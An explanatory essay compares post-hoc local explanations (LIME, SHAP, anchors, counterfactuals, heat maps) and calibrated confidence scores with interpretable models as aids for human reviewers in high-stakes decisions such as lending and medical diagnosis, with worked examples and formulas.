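# Local explanations and confidence scores as substitutes for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

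## What a person reviewing a model's decision is shown

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what illness a patient has and who waits for trial at home. Often a person reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it, and the software may show that reviewer a local explanation and a confidence score. A local explanation is an account of why the model produced that output for that case. A confidence score is a number meant to express how likely the output is to be right. Researchers disagree about whether the two together can replace an interpretable model, which is built so that people can follow its whole path from input to output.

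### One loan application

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. An application there starts on the company's app or website or at a branch, and a customer officer helps to collect the applicant's personal details and the financial statements of the business. The company's model analyses these along with more than 20,000 other variables, some from the central bank's credit registry and some from data vendors. It then generates a report that recommends approval or denial and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour, and makes the decision. The recommendation does not bind the officer. Among the loans that officers approved in 2024, the model had recommended denial for 61%.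 (The figure covers approved loans only, so it does not show how often officers went along with a denial.)

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that gives reviewers both a confidence score and a local explanation. Its model learned from loans that Lending Club, an American online lender, issued between 2007 and 2016, using 18 facts about each loan and borrower, such as income, loan term and existing debt. For one applicant from 2018, the raw score was 0.90. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match the frequencies in past data, lowered it to a 0.61 probability of default. The prototype labels anyone at 0.23 or above a predicted default, including this applicant. The reviewer, who makes the final decision, sees this label alongside four features that raised the score, three that lowered it, two extracts from the lending policy and some figures for context.

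The probability also serves as the confidence score here. If 0.61 is accurate, about six in ten such applicants default, as labelled. An applicant at 0.25 gets the same label, which would then be wrong three times in four. In Tiwari's test on loans from 2018, the model labelled 22,091 borrowers as defaults, and 16,342 of them repaid. A lender may well want a threshold that low, since one default can cost more than several good loans earn. But an officer who reads only the label would be wrong about most of the borrowers it marks as defaults.

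Some designs use a coarser signal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a yellow flag on uncertain predictions. The lender then either agrees with the prediction or overrides it.

The officer also has information that the model lacks. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) mentions a recent job change or a spell of financial hardship, which an officer might consider before overriding a recommendation. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe a bank officer who works through credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order. The officer must now fit the model's listed risk factors into that routine, then follow, modify or override the recommendation.

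### Three questions a reviewer may have

An officer looking at such a screen may want to know whether the output is right, that is, whether this applicant will fail to repay. The officer may also want to know why the model gave that output, including which facts moved the score and by how much. A third concern is how the model behaves on other cases, such as whether it would treat someone with the same income but a shorter work history in the same way, and whether it is regularly wrong about some group of applicants.

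Whether a prediction is correct, why the model made it, and whether the model will work elsewhere are separate questions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which reflected the equipment used rather than the patient's condition. Such a network can be right about a patient for a reason no doctor would accept, and then do badly at a hospital with different machines.

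A confidence score concerns whether the model's output is right, and a local explanation concerns why the model gave it. Neither shows the reviewing officer how the model behaves on other people's cases. To learn that, the officer needs an account of the whole model or a record of its past errors. Without either, the officer has to guess from the case at hand.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), an account of work at the US Department of Defense's research agency, includes a drawing of what users are shown today and what they would be shown in future. In the drawing, today's user sees only the output, "This is a cat (p = 0.93)", and is left asking "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The future user is also given fur, whiskers and claws as the reasons for the output.

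### Black boxes, readable models and explanations

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to follow, as deep neural networks are, or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but judging by its documentation, people could follow it if its owner published it.

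A readable model can be very short. Rudin shows a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The complete list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

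Interpretable models vary in length, and some are readable only in part. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) include both scoring sheets small enough for a doctor to memorise and neural networks that classify an image by comparing it with earlier examples. They distinguish models whose full calculation a person can follow from those that can be followed only partly, and they generally prefer the first kind when the data are a table of meaningful facts.

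Explaining a black-box model requires a separate procedure, run after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Tiwari's list of seven features is one example. A widely used method named SHAP produced it by giving each feature a share of the credit for the score, which makes it a feature attribution. Another common form, the counterfactual explanation, names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In Rudin's example, a refused applicant learns that the loan would have gone through with $1,000 less debt. Because the procedure is separate from the model, its explanation can differ from what the model computes. Faithfulness is how closely the two match. The rule list needs no second procedure because it is interpretable by design, so a 19-year-old man can look up the rule that produced his prediction.

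Feature attributions and counterfactuals of this kind are local, since they cover one case, while a whole-model account covers behaviour across cases. Tiwari also produced a whole-model account by averaging the size of the SHAP shares over the 2018 loans, and found that interest rate, loan term and home ownership moved the scores most. That ranking is still a post-hoc summary, and an officer could not use it to work out an applicant's score. The rule list provides both kinds of explanation, because its four lines are the whole model and the line that applied explains the individual case.

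A language model can also generate text that gives reasons for its answer and a level of certainty. Neither the stated reasons nor the stated confidence is guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer.

### High stakes and the human reviewer

Machine learning developed through tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts these with high-stakes decisions, in which even one wrong answer may be too many. Whether mistakes can be corrected also matters. Rudin and colleagues think people can probably do without interpretable models where someone can check and correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A refused loan is harder to check, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

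The European Union's AI Act lists such uses in law. *Recital 58*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes credit scoring as high-risk because it determines people's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and because it may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The recital also covers public benefits, health and life insurance, and emergency triage. A system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classes as high-risk a tool that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit.

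Organisations put a person in the process for several reasons besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role, including justifying a decision, bearing responsibility for it and slowing things down. The Zhejiang lender's reason was commercial. It ran without loan officers from 2021 until mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, its model could no longer offset high risks with high rates, and it rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. Chen and colleagues report that the company then hired officers to make the final decisions.

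Another motive is legal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the natural reading is that a person must take part in each decision, whereas the AI Act requires effective oversight by someone who can step in but need not join every case. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The rules will cover credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded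 that most of the evidence suggested reviewers could not meet such requirements.

### How post-hoc explanation became the usual answer

Readable models are the older tradition. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces its roots to regression, more than 200 years ago, and to rule-learning programs from the 1960s on. Lenders long scored applicants with logistic regression and decision trees, which were easy to interpret and validate, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). Early logic-based AI systems could supply a trace of their steps, though Gunning and Aha add that a summary of inner workings often didn't help users understand. The abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, dates to van Lent and colleagues in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*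 (2021).

Later methods, such as random forests and deep neural networks, performed very well, but people could not follow them. In August 2016 DARPA presented a research programme on the problem to prospective bidders. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divided the programme into explainable models, the interface that delivers an explanation and the psychology of explanation. Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying how people come to understand an explanation. DARPA had three strategies in mind: changing deep networks so that they produce explanations, building readable models, and probing a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. Its example of the third strategy was the method now known as LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016.

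Readable models were part of the plan, but in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) credit the programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream, while readable designs became something of an afterthought. It helped that the EU adopted the GDPR in the same year, because many people found a "right to explanation" in it and firms needed something to offer. Convenience probably mattered too, since a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs will work on a system already in use. A decade later, Afroogh and colleagues cite critics who describe the field as "in trouble" or already "dead".

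### Three positions

One position is to keep the black-box model and explain each decision. An officer who sees which facts affected the score can compare them with what the applicant has said, and overrule the model when the reasons for the score look wrong.

Another approach is to rely on confidence scores that developers have tested against real outcomes, and to refer doubtful cases to a person, which researchers call deferral or selective prediction. Afroogh and colleagues partly support this approach when they call for experts to verify a system's outputs instead of explaining them after the fact.

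Rudin wants developers to build an interpretable model from the start whenever the stakes are high. One rule she proposes for discussion would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

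## The case for explaining each decision separately

People who would keep the black-box model and explain each decision start from the reviewer's situation. A loan officer has limited time to decide on one applicant and already knows a lot about lending. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with what doctors know about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction, without needing to know how the model makes predictions for other patients.

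### Any model, at no cost in accuracy

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), the same researchers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, argued more broadly that because LIME and similar methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, developers can use whichever model predicts best, even if it is too long to read. They thought this mattered most for text, images and sound. Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, for example, involves too many words for a short list of rules, even before accounting for how "not" changes the meaning of the words after it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, also attribute the appeal of these methods to the promise of keeping full accuracy, but prove that the explanations can be uninformative about complex models.

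There are practical advantages too. A bank can replace its model without retraining its officers to read a new kind of explanation, and can compare two models in the same format. It can also give a statistician more detail than an applicant. (Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network can't serve as its own explanation, so they look for a simpler model that approximates it around one case. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, add that even a readable model can mislead people. They simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model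 began to give weight to irrelevant features. They concluded that a more flexible model with good explanations could be more interpretable than the linear one.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that the person can do all of this without knowing the model's internal logic. People can hold about seven items in working memory, while a modern network may have more than ten million parameters.

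Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that law or ethics may require exact explanations in some fields, and that a readable model may be preferable to a black box when it is just as accurate. This is fairly close to the rule that Rudin proposed for discussion, so much of the disagreement is about how often a readable model is just as accurate.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near one case. Suppose a classifier has rated a film review as positive. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with words removed at random and runs every copy through the classifier. It then fits a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present. The weights are chosen to minimise

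$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the copy $z$, and $g(z)$ is the linear model's output. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives less weight to copies that are further from the original review $x$. A cap on the number of words, ten in several of the experiments, keeps the explanation short. The explanation consists of the remaining words and their weights. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of removing words.

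LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. To test whether the explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used models they could read themselves, each relying on at most ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average, though this is a fairly easy test because the models were simple. The researchers also note that LIME will fail if a model is far from linear even near the case being explained, or if the pieces LIME divides the input into can't account for the prediction. For example, no patch of a picture explains why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro".

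### SHAP and a worked example

SHAP applies Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. The players here are the features, and the payout is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. With $d$ features in the set $F$, the share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

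The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep this applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The formula is equivalent to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the average changes when feature $j$ is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

A lender might use a model that scores loan applicants on whether they have high income and whether they have low debt. Applicants with both score 0.8, those with exactly one score 0.5, and those with neither score 0.2. The four combinations of income and debt are equally common, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.45 or more. Before the lender knows anything about an applicant, the expected score is the average of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.5.

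Now consider the applicant with both advantages. If income comes first, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. Low debt then raises it from 0.65 to 0.8. In the other order, debt accounts for the first 0.15 and income for the second. So income's share is

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.65-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.65)=0.15$$

Debt's share is also 0.15, and 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15 equals the score of 0.8. The same calculation for the other types gives this table.

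| Income | Debt | Score | Decision | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.8 | Approved | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| High | High | 0.5 | Approved | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Low | Low | 0.5 | Approved | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Low | High | 0.2 | Refused | −0.15 | −0.15 |

For the same model, LIME would give high income a weight of 0.30, leaving aside any adjustment that shrinks the weights, because a linear model fits these scores exactly if it starts at 0.2 and adds 0.30 for high income and 0.30 for low debt. Both this weight and the SHAP value of 0.15 are correct. LIME's weight compares high income with low income, while the SHAP value compares high income with the average applicant, who is halfway between. An officer who sees "income: 0.15" needs to know which comparison was used.

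Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus a contribution from each feature. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions for such explanations. The starting value and contributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must contribute nothing. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's contribution must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

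*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof gives a unique answer only after someone has fixed the definition of $v$, and that choice can change the attributions. Suppose a model uses only income, scoring 0.8 for high and 0.2 for low, in a town where half the people have high income and low debt and the other half have low income and high debt. One common definition varies the unknown features independently of the known ones, so a high earner's income gets the full 0.30 and debt gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee's original definition uses what the known features imply about the unknown ones. Since low debt implies high income in this town, income and debt then get 0.15 each, although the model never uses debt. In the four-type example the two definitions agree, because income carries no information about debt.

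Exact calculation also takes much more computation as features are added, since each one doubles the number of subsets. The 18 features in Tiwari's loan prototype give 262,144 subsets. Software designed to work with any model therefore estimates the shares from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, runs a regression like LIME's, with weights chosen so that it produces Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending and medicine, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast method that needs no sampling.

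### Anchors

A reader can't tell from a list of weights which other cases it applies to. LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader may then expect "not" to count in favour of a film that another review calls "not good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explaining predictions with rules that specify where they apply. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model gives the same prediction at least, say, 95% of the time, whatever the other features are. That percentage is the anchor's precision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions.

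For the loan applicant with both advantages, "high income" is an anchor by itself. Everyone with high income scores at least 0.5 and gets approved, so the precision is 100% and the coverage is half of all applicants. "Low debt" works equally well. The refused applicant's anchor has two conditions, low income and high debt, and covers a quarter of applicants.

To find an anchor in a real model, the program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by running sampled cases through the model and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It then returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. For one model of Lending Club loans, it found that a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict "bad loan".

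Anchors are more precise than LIME's weights but cover fewer cases. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who predicted a model's answers on new cases from a single explanation, for nine combinations of dataset and model. Users who applied LIME's weights to every case were right 66% to 81% of the time. Users with anchors were right at least 93% of the time, but the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases. For a person near the model's decision boundary, an anchor can need so many conditions that it applies to almost no one else.

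### Counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues' standard example is an applicant whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000, and who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, a program looks for altered data $x'$ that give the desired score $y'$ while staying as close as possible to the applicant's real data $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

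$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises distance. The program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ normally varies, so that changes in income and age become comparable. Summing absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

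In the loan example, the applicant with neither advantage scores 0.2 and needs 0.45. Either high income or low debt alone would raise the score to 0.5. The two changes are equally large by this measure, so there are two nearest counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several in any case, since an applicant may be able to pay off a debt but not to find a better job.

The SHAP values for this applicant, −0.15 for income and −0.15 for debt, could easily mislead someone who wanted the same advice. Cancelling one of them gives 0.35, which is still a refusal. But moving from low to high income replaces −0.15 with +0.15, a gain of 0.30, which is enough for approval.

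The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When they first measured distance without scaling the features, one explanation changed a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Some explanations also used fractional or negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. The researchers had to rescale the distance and restrict race to those two values before the results described possible students.

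### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the parts of the picture that counted most. LIME can produce one from its greyed-out patches, while other methods use the network's internals. The simplest of these calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains the output itself rather than its sensitivity to small changes. This method starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each artificial neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a score. The pixel scores add up to the output, much as SHAP values add up to the difference from the average.

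### What explanations have caught

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to test whether explanations help people notice one. They trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

The researchers showed ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from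 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

The experiment was small, as the paper acknowledges, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow just by looking again. The flaw was also unusually easy to recognise, because anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf. A loan officer who reads that home ownership lowered a score would find it harder to judge whether it should have.

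Ribeiro and colleagues also found a flaw that nobody had planted, in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. A classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism correctly labeled 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model, but people recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one once they saw explanations.

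Lapuschkin and colleagues made a similar discovery in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 images. One classifier recognised horses about as well as a neural network did, but its heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This test strengthens the finding considerably because it checks the heat map against the model's behaviour.

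Explanations have also exposed reliance on race. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for five law students to have an average predicted grade. For the two black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score. *Anchors* reports a rule from a model of reoffending that predicted rearrest for unmarried black men who had one to five prior offences and whose crime was not against property. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large statistical studies to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

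### Adding explanations up

In most of these cases, people testing the model discovered something about its general behaviour. A reviewer looking at a single case might never learn that the model always relies on snow. Trials are needed to determine whether explanations improve that reviewer's decisions. But supporters of local explanations can respond to the criticism that they are too narrow by collecting many of them.

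In the loan table, for example, high income or low debt always adds 0.15 to the score, and low income or high debt always subtracts 0.15. Anyone with all four explanations can reconstruct every score by starting at 0.5 and adding the values for income and debt.

If the lender switches to a model that gives 0.8 to applicants with both advantages and 0.2 to everyone else, the average falls to 0.35. High income then has a SHAP value of 0.225 for an applicant with low debt, but only 0.075 for an applicant with high debt. A single explanation would not reveal this difference, but a chart of many would show that applicants with the same income have different SHAP values for it. Lundberg and colleagues drew such charts for a model of mortality built from the records of 14,407 Americans. A blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

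Charts of this kind also show differences between people that an average hides. In a ranking by average size, such as Tiwari's, a feature that matters a great deal to a few borrowers could rank low. Lundberg and colleagues plotted one dot per person, so they could see that some abnormal test results were unimportant for most people but very important for a few.

Thousands of explanations are too many for a person to read, so some methods choose which ones to show. SP-LIME, from the original LIME paper, scores each feature's importance from its weights across all the explanations. It then picks cases one by one, each time taking the case whose explanation adds the most important features not yet covered. Ribeiro and colleagues chose anchors in a similar way. For one model that predicts reoffending, a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen anchors together covered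 about half.

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heat maps by similarity. For the horse classifier they found four groups: horses with riders, the source tag in upright pictures, the source tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The method also revealed a flaw in the neural network that had looked sound on horses: the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they checked the heat maps by eye.

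Hospitals and banks could use the same idea to monitor a model in use. Lundberg and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, using records of 147,000 procedures. They explained the model's errors rather than its predictions. Partway through the data, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the overall error rate, but the chart for one of the rooms showed when it began. Using another chart, they found a temporary fault in the hospital's records system that nobody had noticed. This kind of monitoring requires the true outcomes. A hospital knows within hours how long an operation took, but a lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays.

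Supporters think this is better than summarising the model directly, because a single simple summary of a complex model has to be wrong about some cases, whereas each local explanation can stay accurate for its own case and the general pattern emerges from the collection. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much of the model such a collection captures. They average the SHAP or LIME values at each level of a feature, add the averages up across features, and check how well the total predicts the model's output on new cases. SHAP did best on the real datasets they tested, where features tend to depend on one another. When features were independent, it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, an older method that charts the average prediction as one feature changes.

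Simple addition still loses any effect that depends on a combination of features. For the lender's second model, Selbæk and Hammer's procedure would give 0.65 instead of 0.8 to applicants with both advantages, and 0.05 instead of 0.2 to those with neither. It recovers two-thirds of the variation in the scores, even though every explanation it used was exact.

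## The case for confidence scores and handing uncertain cases to people

Suppose two people with the same income and debt apply for a loan, and the model approves both. One repays and the other defaults. Their SHAP values are identical, because SHAP values depend only on the model and the data. An explanation can therefore be exact and still leave the officer with no idea how often approvals like these end in default, which a well-tested confidence score would provide.

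Supporters of confidence scores argue that a reviewer improves on the model's decisions only by overruling it when it is wrong, and so needs to know which outputs to doubt. Reviewers also have limited time, and scores show them which cases to spend it on. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues said a diagnostic network should hand control to doctors whenever its confidence is low. They also thought that people have a natural feel for probabilities. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) warns, however, that people can misread even accurate probabilities.

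Scores are also easier to check than explanations. Anyone with a record of outcomes can collect the outputs that the model scored at 0.9 and count how many were right. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who defend explanation in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, concede that there are no comparable correct answers against which to check explanations.

### Trusting a tested tool

Medicine provides the best-known argument for putting testing before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century because they had evidence that it worked, even though they didn't know how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

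Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the term Validation View for the position that a clinician is justified in using a black-box system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. Holm quotes Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), who want "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. Such validation requires much more than a good accuracy figure, and it would also supply the record of past errors that a local explanation lacks. *To explain or not to explain?* reports a related argument, that health professionals would rather make good use of a trustworthy source than fully understand how it works.

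However, a test covers only the conditions tested. Rudin's x-ray network, which had learned to use the word "portable", could have passed a trial in any hospital that used its portable machines in the same way. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, fail to reflect everyday practice and go out of date quickly. They argue that developers needn't choose between validation and explanation, since they can do both, and an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

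They also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate x-ray machines. This objection seems weak, because knowing how to operate a machine is different from having an explanation of each image. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that aspirin acts on human bodies, which differ fairly little from one hospital to the next, while a model may depend on local equipment or on how staff fill in forms. Supporters of validation can answer that developers should test at many sites and that hospitals should use a model only for the tasks and patients it was tested on. That would solve much of the problem, but it would be expensive.

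Holm makes a different objection, using an example from Bjerring and Busch. A system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. A doctor who can say only that the system is usually right can't help her weigh that option against the others. Holm limits this objection to decisions that doctor and patient make together, and accepts that tested accuracy may be enough elsewhere.

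### Where a score comes from

A neural network that chooses between several answers first computes a raw number for each, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}}$$

The network gives the answer with the largest $p_k$, and that $p_k$ is the usual confidence score. For example, logits of 2.2 for "repay" and 0 for "default" produce the output "repay" with a score of 0.9, but the formula does not guarantee that 0.9 is a true probability.

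Confidence scores can also come from agreement among models. A developer can train ten networks from different random starting points and treat a case as doubtful when they disagree. Training ten large networks takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its artificial neurons each time, and measures how much the answer varies. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared this method with plain softmax scores. The two did almost equally well on two sets of small images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the network's error rate on the 60% of images it was most confident about was 10% with softmax scores and more than 20% with dropout.

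Language models can supply softmax scores too, if the developer poses a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each option. Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, did this with a model that helps sales staff decide whether to commit to a price. The scores matched its accuracy much better than the confidence it stated in words. (Stated confidence tends to run high: Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 language models claimed 88% on average and were right 79% of the time.)

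### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat P$ for the score,

$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

No finite set of cases can establish this exactly, because few outputs share precisely the same score. Researchers therefore sort outputs into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

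$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of outputs, $\text{acc}$ is the share of outputs in the bin that were right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average score.

Take a model that has produced 200 outputs. It scored 100 of them at 0.9, and 80 of those were right. It scored the other 100 at 0.6, and 60 were right. The gap is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so

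$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.8-0.9|+\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.6-0.6|=0.05$$

The average doesn't show that all of the error is among the high scores, where a reviewer is least likely to look. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also report the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 here.

Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. The model is right on 140 of the 200 outputs, so scoring every output at 0.7 would give a calibration error of zero, but it would not help the reviewer tell the safer outputs from the riskier ones.

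### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the larger networks of 2017, most of which had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. One likely cause is that training rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct answer. Even after the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can improve its training score by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to new cases, where the network makes more mistakes.

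Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before applying softmax. A $T$ above 1 pulls the scores towards an even split. The developer chooses $T$ to give the correct answers as much probability as possible (minimising the negative log-likelihood) on cases that the network did not train on. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. For a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits thousands of numbers instead of one, raised the error to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of cases used for the adjustment.

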